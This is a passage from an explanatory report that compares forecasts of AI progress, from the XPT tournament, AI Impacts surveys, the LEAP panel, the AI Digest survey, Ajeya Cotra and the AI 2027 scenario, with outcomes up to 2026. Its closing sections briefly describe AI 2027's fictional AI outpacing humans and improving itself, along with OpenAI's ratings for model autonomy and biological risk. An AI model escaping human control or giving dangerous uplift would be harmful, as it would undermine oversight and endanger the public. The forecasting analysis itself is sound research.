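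It is unclear which way better experts would have moved the result. People who build language models might have beaten the superforecasters by more. But the researchers Steinhardt had talked to before 2022 seemed to expect less progress than the forecasters did, and they were the kind of experts critics said the XPT lacked. The specialists who did join the four-month tournament may have been unusually interested in how fast AI was moving.

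### The public, the median and the simple trend

The gap between superforecasters and experts was small compared with the gap between either group and the public. The institute also collected forecasts from educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median XPT participant. That would put a typical member of this group at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament.

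On these 38 questions, combining forecasts also improved accuracy. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than an individual's forecast. That gain was more than five times as large as the widest gap between groups of participants, so asking more people would have helped more than choosing which group to ask.

But individual participants did not beat either of the mechanical forecasts, "no change" and trend extrapolation. The median forecast did not beat trend extrapolation either, and there is only weak evidence that it beat "no change". The institute attributes this to the many questions about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, where a formula that predicts no dramatic change is hard to beat.

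This result reflects less badly on the forecasters for AI than for other subjects. "No change" was a very poor forecast for a benchmark like MATH, where the record rose by nearly 20 points in the year after Minerva. Extrapolating the trend is a stronger baseline, but a straight line through the MATH record up to 29 June 2022 would have been almost flat, and including one more day would have made it steep. Across the 38 questions, though, months of debate between superforecasters and experts produced forecasts that were not measurably more accurate than extrapolating the trend.

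More XPT questions will resolve in 2030, but some may be useless for measuring forecasting skill. The organisers asked for predictions of MATH and MMLU scores in that year, and Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years of release. Once every good system scores near the maximum, predicting the record takes no skill. The institute will also re-examine whether accurate forecasters hold distinctive views about long-run risks, since accuracy on the first 38 questions had almost no correlation with those views.

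Among the XPT questions due to resolve in 2030, the sharpest disagreement is about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. The outcome depends solely on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms by 2030 that it exists. The superforecasters' median probability was 1%, and the AI experts' was 9%.

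## Surveys and panels of AI experts, superforecasters and the public

The XPT's results on AI came from a few dozen specialists at most, but much larger groups have answered similar questions. Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed researchers who publish AI papers. Since June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In most of the outcomes known so far, as in the XPT, AI became capable sooner than the typical respondent expected.

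### Four surveys of AI researchers

In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, AI Impacts invited people who had recently published at leading AI research venues to take its survey on AI progress. Almost all the questions in the first three editions were identical, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). The fourth edition went out in December 2024, but its results appeared only in September 2026.

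A Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), describes the latest AI Impacts survey. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at one of five conferences or in one journal. It received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%, and analysed 1,580 of them after removing those from people it had invited by mistake.

The best-known question is about "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. These are the years by which the researchers, taken together, gave it a 50% chance of arriving:

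| Edition | 50% chance by | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

The date barely moved in the first six years and then came forward by 17 years over the next two editions. A large revision can be consistent with good forecasting, since people should change their minds when they get surprising news, and ChatGPT came out between the second survey and the third. But in 2023 AI Impacts also expanded the survey from two conferences to six venues and roughly quadrupled the number of participants, so part of the 12-year jump may come from having different respondents. The five-year move from 2023 to 2024 is easier to interpret because both surveys drew on six venues.

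The headline years also depend on how the analysts process the answers. For each milestone, a researcher supplies three pairs of a year and a probability, such as 10% by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2090. The analysts fit a smooth curve $F_i(t)$ to each person's three points and then combine everyone's curves. Both steps require judgement, as Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out. If the analysts average the curves, the headline year is the $t$ that solves

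$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}F_i(t)=0.5$$

If three researchers give a milestone a 95%, a 45% and a 10% chance of arriving by 2040, the average is 50%, so the headline year is 2040. Yet only one of the three thinks the milestone is more likely than not to arrive by then. A headline year of 2042 therefore doesn't necessarily mean that half of the researchers expect the milestone by then.

Wording makes an even bigger difference. In the 2024 edition, AI Impacts also asked when machines would be able to take over every occupation, and the 50% year was 2098, 56 years later than for every task. Taken literally, the two answers contradict each other, because machines that beat people at every task could do any job. Portfolio reports that the researchers are unsure why the gap is so large, but think the different definitions and phrasing contribute. The 2023 edition had a similar gap, and the blogger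 Zvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, called that edition full of contradictions. Perhaps "every occupation" makes people picture particular jobs that they can't imagine a machine doing. The gap between the two wordings is about three times as large as the whole shift since 2016. The trend in answers to one fixed question is more informative than any single year.

Most of the people AI Impacts writes to never reply, and those who do may not be representative. *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace 2024) presented the third edition of the survey, which had a response rate of 15%. A reader objected that researchers who were unconcerned about AI might not have opened the survey. The response rate has since fallen to 10%. Katja Grace complains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people underestimate how robust the method is because they misunderstand it.

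It isn't clear which way the bias would go on the timing questions. Sarma and colleagues worry that surveys like this attract researchers who are optimistic about their field's potential, which would make the dates too early. But the leading AI companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts draws on, so the survey probably has too few of their researchers, including some of the people who knew most about upcoming models. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart also acknowledge that the respondents, though experts in AI, have no special skill at forecasting.

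### A maths milestone expected in 2054

AI Impacts also asked about narrower milestones, including solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute listed these seven problems in 2000, and mathematicians have solved only one. The median date researchers gave in December 2024 was about 2054, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Benjamin Todd writes about AI and sits on the LEAP panel.

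In September 2026, 21 months after the survey, OpenAI claimed that one of its models had solved the Millennium problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Nobody has formally validated the result yet, and Todd says doing so could take several years.

OpenAI's other claims concern less famous problems. In May 2026 it announced that a model had disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points on a flat surface can be the same distance apart (The Washington Post, *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor*, 2026). In October it released hundreds more results. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, but OpenAI warned that the rest could contain errors.

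Some support also comes from outside the company. Epoch AI, which measures AI progress, accepts on its *FrontierMath* page on open problems that AI systems have solved several previously unsolved problems posed by Erdős. It adds that it is difficult to know whether those problems matter or how hard people had tried to solve them.

If the Navier–Stokes proof holds up, the milestone arrived about 28 years before the researchers' median date. If it fails, whether the milestone has been reached depends on whether a less famous problem counts, and the words "such as" leave that open. Either way, the researchers don't seem to have expected anything like this so soon. Their median left a 50% chance that AI would reach the milestone before 2054, so one early result can't prove that their forecast was unreasonable, but even Todd, who expected faster progress than most, had given a Millennium solution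 only a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

The LEAP experts looked much more optimistic on a similar question. In 2025, they gave a median probability of 60% that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially assist in solving one, by 2040. But "substantially assist" is an easier test, and the experts disagreed widely. Murphy and colleagues found that a quarter of them put the chance above 81% and another quarter below 30%.

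### Who answers LEAP's questions

LEAP's organisers tried to recruit the experts policymakers would be most likely to consult. The 339 experts at launch consisted of 119 people working on AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry and 68 economists. Most of the economists and just over half of the computer scientists were professors. Twenty of the people from industry worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia.

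The panel also has 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The institute weights the public's answers to match the US population, but most of these participants took an active part in earlier studies, so they are probably more used to estimating probabilities than a random sample of Americans.

The institute plans to continue the monthly surveys until 2028 to see how the same people change their minds. For most quantities, panelists give a range as well as a central forecast. For example, the median expert's central forecast was that generative AI would assist with 18% of US working hours in 2030. The median answer for the 25th percentile was 9%, so the typical expert saw a 75% chance that AI would assist with at least 9% of hours.

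Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey, which is short for forecasting a long list of quantities. Todd describes his own answers as rushed. Murphy and colleagues tested whether careless answers could explain why the public expected less progress than the experts did. They compared members of the public who had forecast accurately in other studies with those who had not, and neither group leaned systematically towards faster or slower progress. Carelessness therefore probably does not explain the public's lower forecasts. The comparison does not show how much better the experts would have done with more time.

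### Where the groups differ

The clearest division is between the public and everyone else. In the first three surveys, the public's median forecast for 2030 implied less progress than the experts' in 71% of cases and more in 21%. The public expected AI to assist with 10% of working hours in 2030, compared with 18% for the experts, and expected self-driving cars to provide 12% of ride-hailing trips, compared with the experts' 20%.

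In the 2025 surveys, superforecasters and experts mostly agreed, and where they differed, the experts tended to expect more progress. In a typical case, the median expert predicted 92 gigawatts of capacity for the world's largest data centres by the end of 2030, the median superforecaster 86 and the public 83. The gap between experts and superforecasters was not statistically significant.

Different types of experts gave similar forecasts. The institute compared the answers of economists, computer scientists, industry staff and policy specialists on every question about AI progress. Of 408 comparisons, 32 (7.8%) were statistically significant, when chance would produce about 5%. This counts somewhat against the common belief that economists doubt AI and company employees oversell it. But with only 68 economists and 20 people from the leading companies, the institute could easily have missed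 moderate differences.

Individuals within each group disagreed much more. The most optimistic quarter of experts thought that AI-discovered drugs would bring in at least half of the revenue from newly approved US drugs in 2040, while the least optimistic quarter put the figure at 10% or less. Murphy and colleagues attribute 51% of the total variation in experts' forecasts to disagreement between people and 49% to each person's own uncertainty. A policymaker who consults only one expert from the panel could therefore get a very different forecast depending on which expert they choose.

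By spring 2026, the superforecasters had moved closer to the experts and on some questions had overtaken them. The Forecasting Research Institute twice asked how important AI would be by 2040, using the statistician Nate Silver's scale, where 7 is a "technology of the decade", 8 one of the century and 9 one of the millennium. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the institute's report on its eighth survey, reports that between summer 2025 and spring 2026 the average expected level rose from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters and from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts who answered both times. The public's average barely moved, from 7.18 to 7.25.

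In the same survey, the superforecasters gave slightly earlier dates than the experts for artificial general intelligence (AGI). The institute defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a top-tenth professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median forecast in both groups was an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

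This milestone should come before the one AI Impacts asked about, when machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Yet more than a year earlier, AI Impacts respondents had given 2042 for that harder milestone. LEAP requires a majority of panelists to agree that AGI exists, which might add some delay, and the two surveys sampled different people. Even so, it is hard to treat either date as a measurement of what "AI experts" believe.

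### LEAP forecasts against outcomes

Several LEAP forecasts have already met a result, even where the official deadline is still ahead, because a record score or time can normally only rise. The table gives the medians for each group that the institute or Todd reports:

| Question | Median forecasts | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score by 2030 | Experts 75%, public 50% | 94% by September 2026 |
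| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) score in 2026 | Experts 14% | At least 33%; 53% according to Todd |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) score by end of 2030 | Experts 33% | As above |
| METR 80% time horizon by end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Share of work assisted by AI at end of 2025 | Most panelists about 4% | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

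The largest miss was on FrontierMath, a benchmark of problems that a doctoral student in mathematics might spend several days solving. AI passed the experts' forecast for 2030 about four years early. 23% of experts and 6% of the public had expected a score of 90% or more by 2030. Todd had forecast 32% for the end of 2026 and says most panelists forecast less, but the score was already 40% at the end of 2025.

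Todd thinks he went wrong partly by misreading the scale. Benchmark scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve, so equal gains in ability don't produce equal gains in score. In log-odds, the unit that Good Judgment's algorithm averaged, a rise from 2% to 4% is a step of 0.71. A rise from 10% to 20% is a similar step, 0.81, but a rise from 10% to 12% is only 0.20. Anyone who sees a score go from 2% to 4% and expects about two points a year from then on will soon be forecasting far too low. He also didn't know in early 2025 whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, and he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued.

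In late 2025, the median expert forecast a score of 14% on the hard set of LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon afterwards, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* took this as a sign that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. The evidence is weaker than the percentages suggest, because the hard set had just 15 problems, as a commenter on the report pointed out. The best models had solved one each when the question went out, the median expert forecast about two, and GPT-5.2 solved five.

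A model with a true success rate of 20% on such problems would solve five or more out of 15 about one time in six. The question was about the record, so a lucky record still counts, but five correct answers are weak evidence of how good the models had become. Todd gives 53% for the end of 2025, equivalent to eight of 15 problems. If he is right, luck is no longer a plausible explanation for the record.

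The groups did much better on the METR question. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person, and its 80% time horizon is the length of task that a model completes four times out of five. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model, with a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. (Todd dates this result to April.) That was just above the public's median forecast for the end of the year and about 20 minutes below the other two groups' medians. All three medians will probably prove too low, since the record could still rise for more than seven months. The survey also stayed open until 11 May, so a few panelists may have known about the result when they answered.

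The median expert on the panel expected the horizon on this benchmark to reach eight hours in 2030. Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 would require a doubling about every seven months, but growth from there to eight hours in 2030 would require only one every two and a half to three years. The superforecasters expected eight hours in 2028, which implies a milder slowdown, and the public expected it in 2037. Some slowdown is possible, but the experts seem to have assumed, oddly, that the trend would continue for eight months and then nearly stop.

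The panelists' low forecast for AI-assisted work may have resulted from the starting figure they were given rather than a misjgudment about AI. Murphy and colleagues had shown them a figure of 2% for November 2024, taken from an early version of an economics paper. The economists later revised their estimate to between 1.6% and 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. Most panelists forecast about 4% for the end of 2025, double the figure they were shown. If the outcome of 5.7% is comparable with the revised midpoint, use grew by about 40%, so the panelists overestimated growth even though they underestimated the level.

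Revenue passed the superforecasters' forecast about five months early. Todd's median forecast was much higher, at $225 billion by the end of 2026 for the leading AI companies, and he now suspects it was too optimistic.

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI most, that experts did somewhat better, and that company leaders were only a little too optimistic. There is good evidence that the public expected too little, but his ranking of experts above superforecasters is less certain. It fits the 2025 surveys, in which experts tended to expect slightly more progress, but superforecasters gave the higher forecasts on METR's benchmark. Todd mainly checks whether forecasts were too high or too low, without computing Brier or log scores, and his own forecasts are among those he grades. The questions also depend on the same few AI models.

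Not everything moved faster than the panel expected. Todd notes that he and most other forecasters predicted no large effect on economic output or employment by now. They were right, whereas a group that was bullish about everything would have predicted a large effect.

The Forecasting Research Institute hopes to identify the panelists who were most accurate on questions like these and see what they believe about other topics. It will need questions on which AI falls short of expectations to distinguish skill from optimism.

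### The disputed 23%

One LEAP finding spread in a form the panelists had not given. Murphy and colleagues described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI by 2030. In the rapid one, AI writes prize-worthy novels, outcompetes any human software engineer and compresses years of research into days or weeks. In the slow one, AI remains a useful assistant. The first version of their report put the average expert's probability at 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one.

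But the question asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario in December 2030 as the closest match to reality. Critics pointed out that the expected vote share for a scenario can differ from its probability. Suppose one expert is certain that progress will be moderate but expects a quarter of the panel to call it rapid. A second expert sees a 25% chance of progress so fast that everybody will call it rapid, and otherwise expects no votes for that scenario. Both experts expect an average vote share of 25% for the rapid scenario, although the first gives rapid progress no chance.

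In general, if $P(w)$ is the probability of each possible future $w$ and $s_w$ is the share of panelists who would choose "rapid" in that future, the expected share is

$$\sum_w P(w)\,s_w$$

This equals the probability that the rapid scenario wins the vote only if the panel would be unanimous in every future. A scenario can also be the closest match without most of its details coming true, so even if the rapid scenario did have a 23% chance of winning, that would not be the chance of AI doing everything it describes.

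The institute accepted the criticism and reworded its report to describe expected votes. The original design had a sensible rationale, since scenarios this vague need a judge, and a panel vote is at least a definite outcome.

### Economic forecasts that remain open

Several of the same researchers later asked for the probabilities directly. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed academic economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. They again used slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for 2030, and told respondents that these described what AI could do as cheaply and reliably as people, even if regulation or habit delayed its use. The average economist gave a 61.4% chance to moderate or rapid progress.

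Despite this, every group forecast only modest economic change. The median respondent in each group expected US output to grow by 2.5% a year, while government agencies and private forecasters typically assume 2.0% over the medium run and 1.7% over the long run. The groups also expected a small fall in the share of adults working or looking for work, about what an ageing population alone would produce.

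The respondents then forecast the same quantities under each scenario. If progress is rapid, the economists expect growth of 3.5% a year and a fall in labour force participation from 62% to 55% by 2050. The paper attributes roughly half of that fall to AI, equivalent to about 10 million lost jobs. These changes would be large, but the US grew at a similar rate in the years after the Second World War.

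Asking the question in two parts shows why people disagree. For example, two economists might both expect growth of 3.5% with rapid AI progress and 2.5% without it, but put the chance of rapid progress at 10% and 50%. Their overall forecasts would be 2.6% and 3.0%. Two others might both put the chance at 30% and expect 2.5% growth without rapid progress, but expect 3% and 10% with it. Their forecasts would be 2.65% and 4.75%. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed mostly in the second way, about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive. Someone who has predicted benchmark results accurately may therefore have no advantage in predicting growth or jobs.

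As on LEAP, the differences between groups were small compared with the differences within them. The groups were further apart on policy. Among economists, 71.8% supported retraining for workers, but only 13.7% supported a job guarantee. The public, by contrast, supported both targeted help and broader measures such as a job guarantee or a universal basic income.

None of the paper's forecasts has resolved, since they are for 2030 and 2050. Researchers will be able to score only the forecasts for the scenario that occurs. If AI progress is moderate, for example, they won't learn whether the economists were right about the effects of rapid progress. The respondents' estimates of how six policies would change growth and employment will be even harder to check, because nobody can observe the same economy both with and without a policy.

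## Independent AI forecasters and their published predictions

Unlike most people in the XPT and on LEAP, independent AI forecasters publish their predictions in their own surveys, yearly lists and long scenarios. Many of these predictions have now resolved. The forecasters did fairly well on benchmark scores for 2025 and overestimated how much the public would worry about AI. They also underestimated the leading AI companies' revenue by the end of that year, predicting about half the actual figure.

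These forecasters tend to expect fast progress, so they may look skilled only because progress has been fast. The evidence so far suggests that optimism doesn't fully explain their record, but that evidence comes from too few independent events to settle the question.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

AI Digest (2025), a website that explains AI progress, asked its readers to forecast where AI would stand at the end of 2025. The survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. AI Digest advertised it mainly in its newsletter and on X, and the 421 people who took part were not selected for their skill.

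Epoch AI later analysed the survey results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. 73% of respondents said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, but most of those had five years or less. Half expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030, much earlier than the researchers AI Impacts surveyed that winter expected. Three-quarters of the AI Digest respondents also saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

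These are the results for the questions with numerical answers. Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer, and the last column gives the share of those ranges that contained it.

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Level when the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome | Ranges containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
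| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (hacking competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% | 73% |

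Overall, about 77% of the ranges contained the outcome, which is close to the 80% that good calibration requires and much better than the UK experts did on COVID-19. But only about a third of the AI Digest respondents gave ranges, and they may have been more careful than the rest.

### How good the benchmark forecasts were

The two nearly perfect medians in the table are not quite as impressive as they look. The FrontierMath median combined one group of forecasts that was too low with another that was too high. Partway through the survey, OpenAI announced a model called o3 and reported that it had raised the record from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was about 30 points too low before the announcement and about 10 points too high after it. Roughly two-thirds of the respondents answered after the announcement, which happened to put the overall median at 40%.

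On RE-Bench, the starting code scores 0 and a strong human solution scores 1. The final figure of 1.13 comes from one model, Gemini 3 Pro, on five of the seven problems. Epoch AI thinks other models released late in 2025 might have scored higher if tested, in which case the forecast of 1.1 would have been too low.

Among the benchmarks, the forecasts were furthest off on Cybench. Epoch AI read the respondents' explanations and found two likely causes. Some respondents based their forecasts on how hard the tasks seemed instead of extrapolating from past scores. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test because the scores would make their models look dangerous.

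The survey also gave respondents a starting figure that was too low. AI Digest listed 35% as the best score at the time, but the organisers didn't know that the US government's AI Safety Institute had already measured 45%. The median respondent expected a rise of 1.11 in log-odds from 35%, and the same rise from 45% would have reached 71%. The low starting figure could therefore account for almost half of the 20-point miss.

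Respondents were too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified. They argued that companies were training their models to do well on it and that benchmark scores usually climb quickly once they pass the halfway mark. Both arguments were reasonable, and Epoch AI is slightly puzzled that the record stopped at 81%. Some also started their forecasts from the 71.7% that OpenAI had reported for o3, but the organisers later refused to count that score because the model had five attempts at each problem.

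OSWorld scores rose faster than forecast, but the benchmark's maintainers changed most of the tasks in July 2025. The starting score of 24.5% and the final score of 72.6% therefore come from substantially different tests.

### Revenue, public concern and OpenAI's risk ratings

The revenue forecast was too low by almost half. AI Digest's starting figure of $4.7 billion was out of date because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By the end of that year, the three companies' total was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times that starting figure, which is about how much OpenAI grew during 2024. The same growth from $6.4 billion would have given roughly $22 billion. In proportional terms, about half of the miss came from the starting figure, and the rest came from faster growth, as revenue rose to 4.8 times its level a year earlier.

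Epoch AI also considered whether people had confused annualised revenue with the total for the year. It thinks this was not the main cause, since only two of the 33 written explanations were clearly about the whole year.

By contrast, the respondents overestimated how much public concern would grow. The median respondent expected the share of Americans naming technology as the main problem to quadruple, but it rose only slightly. Some of the highest forecasts assumed AI would cause visible job losses during 2025. Epoch AI suspects that many respondents just chose a small round number.

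The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. These were the median probabilities:

| Risk rating | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity rises from low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Model autonomy rises from low to medium | 65% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk rises from medium to high | 30% | Yes |
| Persuasion rises from medium to high | 40% | None, because OpenAI dropped the category |

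The average Brier score on the three resolved questions is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. Most of the error came from the third question. Many respondents underestimated how soon a model would reach the high rating by giving useful help to someone with basic training. They also doubted that a model could help experts devise a truly new threat, and they seem to have been right about that, but either ability was enough for the high rating.

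The score on that question depends on a debatable decision by the organisers. In spring 2025, AI Digest said it couldn't resolve the question because OpenAI had replaced its rating system. The organisers later counted it as a yes. Without that question, the average Brier score falls to 0.14, which is fairly good. The ratings are also OpenAI's own judgements, so respondents had to predict the company's caution as well as its models' abilities.

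### Ajeya Cotra's forecasts

Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, came third in the 2025 survey. She reviewed her entry fairly critically on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. She had been too optimistic about every benchmark except FrontierMath, where scores jumped about a week after she answered. She had also wrongly predicted $17 billion in revenue, but this barely affected her ranking, presumably because nearly everyone else made the same error.

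At first she thought she had misread the revenue question, because the companies' total revenue for 2025 was close to $17 billion. She then realised that she had understood the question but had applied a growth rate to AI Digest's starting figure, which was a bad baseline.

In January 2026, Cotra published a forecast that METR's time horizon for a 50% success rate would reach 24 hours by December, up from a record of just under five hours. In February, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, though with a 95% range from 5 to 66 hours. Cotra, who had by then joined METR, wrote in Planned Obsolescence (2026) that her forecast already looked much too low, and she guessed that the true figure would pass 100 hours by the end of the year. In 2025, by contrast, she had been too optimistic about most benchmarks.

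She had also chosen ten tasks and given AI about an 80% chance of doing each of the five easier ones by December, and about a 20% chance of doing each of the five harder ones. In August, in *Hurtling through 2026*, she judged that AI had clearly done two of the easier tasks, finishing a Pokémon game about as well as a ten-year-old and solving the hardest Olympiad problem. She thought it had probably done a third, making a simple visual novel. She also thought it had done one of the harder tasks "in spirit" by producing mathematics good enough for a top journal, but critics doubted that it could write the paper. No AI had organised a wedding, which was another of the harder tasks.

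Her probabilities implied that AI would complete about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by December. The count was already close to that in August, with more than four months left. She concluded that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. The evidence for this is rough, since she left much of the scoring to two AI models. She also warned that she had picked tasks that were easy to specify, which tend to be easier for AI.

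AI Digest and the AI Futures Project ran their survey again for 2026 and closed entries on 25 January. The questions cover the whole year, and the organizers do not seem to have published any resolutions yet.

### "What 2026 Looks Like"

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, wrote an essay in August 2021 describing how AI might develop in each year up to 2026. This was more than a year before ChatGPT came out. The essay is one of the earliest detailed AI scenarios that people can now check, and the main reason many took his later work seriously.

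In *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), an outside reader graded 35 of its predictions:

| Year described | Correct | Partly correct or ambiguous | Wrong | Share fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 78% |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 50% |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 44% |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 | 54% |

As expected, accuracy fell as the predictions reached further ahead. Getting 44% fully right more than two years ahead is still impressive for a detailed story about a fast-moving technology. But nobody knows how impressive, because there is no rival scenario from 2021 to compare it with, and Kokotajlo didn't give a probability for each event.

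Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* was much more generous, claiming that Kokotajlo "got it all right" before listing some exceptions. Its writer, Scott Alexander, had helped Kokotajlo write AI 2027, so he was not a neutral judge. Two of the exceptions he listed happened sooner than the essay predicted. AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2022, three years early, and the US restricted chip exports to China about a year and a half early. AI propaganda has had less effect than Kokotajlo feared, as he confirmed in a reply to Second Thoughts, a blog about AI.

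### Grading AI 2027

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, the forecaster Eli Lifland and several co-authors published AI 2027, a scenario about a fictional company called OpenBrain. AI takes over the company's coding in early 2027 and becomes far more capable than people by the end of that year. AI 2027 includes many figures so that readers can check the scenario against events as they happen.

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) put progress up to the end of 2025 at about 65% of the predicted pace. To get such a percentage, the authors estimate how fast each quantity is moving compared with the scenario. In effect, they calculate

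$$\text{pace}=\frac{\text{time the scenario needed to reach the current level}}{\text{time that has really passed}}$$

If a quantity takes a year to reach a level that it reached in six months in the scenario, its pace is 50%. The authors then average the results. If the overall pace stays constant, they can also convert it into a date. The scenario begins in April 2025 (2025.25) and reaches automated coding around the start of 2027, so a pace of 75% gives

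$$2025.25+\frac{2027-2025.25}{0.75}\approx 2027.6$$

which is the summer of 2027. At 60%, the date would be early 2028. This conversion assumes that the delay so far will continue at the same rate, although the authors themselves expect growth in computing power to slow.

The 65% is an average of very different results. Here are some of the predictions behind the grading, including one that the authors assessed only in words:

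| Prediction | AI 2027 | Reality |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified record in mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue at the end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

AI 2027, a scenario that many readers considered very aggressive, slightly underestimated AI companies' revenue. Lifland later said that revenue had moved further ahead of the scenario during 2026 and that valuations had roughly caught up with it.

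The average also depends considerably on how the authors group the predictions. Seven of the 15 were about computing power, which grew mostly as they had expected. If each prediction counts equally, progress ran at a mean of 75% of the predicted pace and a median of 84%. The authors instead averaged within categories first, so that computing power would not dominate, and got between 58% and 66%. It counts in their favour that they chose the less flattering method.

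The grade for the forecast of METR's time horizon depends on which version of the prediction one uses. The originally published graph contained an error. Actual progress was 66% of the pace predicted in that graph, but 104% of the pace predicted by a corrected version of the model. A critic who had seen only the original graph would reasonably use the 66% figure.

Second Thoughts objected that the average hides the most important number. The scenario depends on AI speeding up AI research, and Kokotajlo and Lifland put the pace there at only 17%. They replied that this figure was misleadingly harsh. They had overestimated how much AI was already helping when they wrote the scenario, partly because METR had not yet published a trial in which experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI tools. They think the speed-up has since grown about as quickly as they predicted, but from a lower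 starting point. This is plausible, but nobody can measure the speed-up directly, so they are comparing two of their own guesses.

By August 2026 the AI Futures Project had raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%. Some of the increase may come from changes in the calculation. The project had removed old predictions, including those about benchmarks in mid-2025, so the SWE-bench miss no longer counted. It had also removed predictions about computing power in late 2025. These had mostly been on pace, so the two removals probably moved the average in opposite directions.

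The largest miss in the new grading was the prediction about public concern, which had not risen in the poll the authors used. They wondered whether they should have picked a different measure, because AI seemed much more prominent to them than a year before. They may be right, but forecasters tend to have such second thoughts only about predictions they missed. They accepted another miss without qualification. In the scenario, China combines its AI projects into one national effort by mid-2026, and the authors saw no sign that this had happened.

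The AI Futures Project graded its own predictions most generously when they were in words. It judged most of these to be on pace, but some described things that were already true in April 2025, as it admitted about one passage. Readers of its blog challenged other grades. One pointed out that the project had counted predictions about OpenBrain's model Agent-1 as mostly correct, although no real model seemed to have reached the time horizon that the project's graph implied for Agent-1. Another argued that OpenAI and Anthropic had tightened their biological safeguards partly as a precaution, so the tighter safeguards didn't prove that their models could help terrorists.

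Even a fair grading of AI 2027 would not show how well its authors forecast. In a reply to *My AI Predictions for 2027*, one of them said that the scenario was roughly his 80th percentile for speed, meaning he thought there was about a four in five chance of slower progress. Progress at 65% or 75% of the scenario's pace would therefore not surprise him, and 100% would have been faster than he expected. The scenario's most dramatic claims are also about 2027. Until then it mostly continues existing trends, so a good score so far is weak evidence about whether AI will suddenly start to improve itself.

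### The State of AI Report

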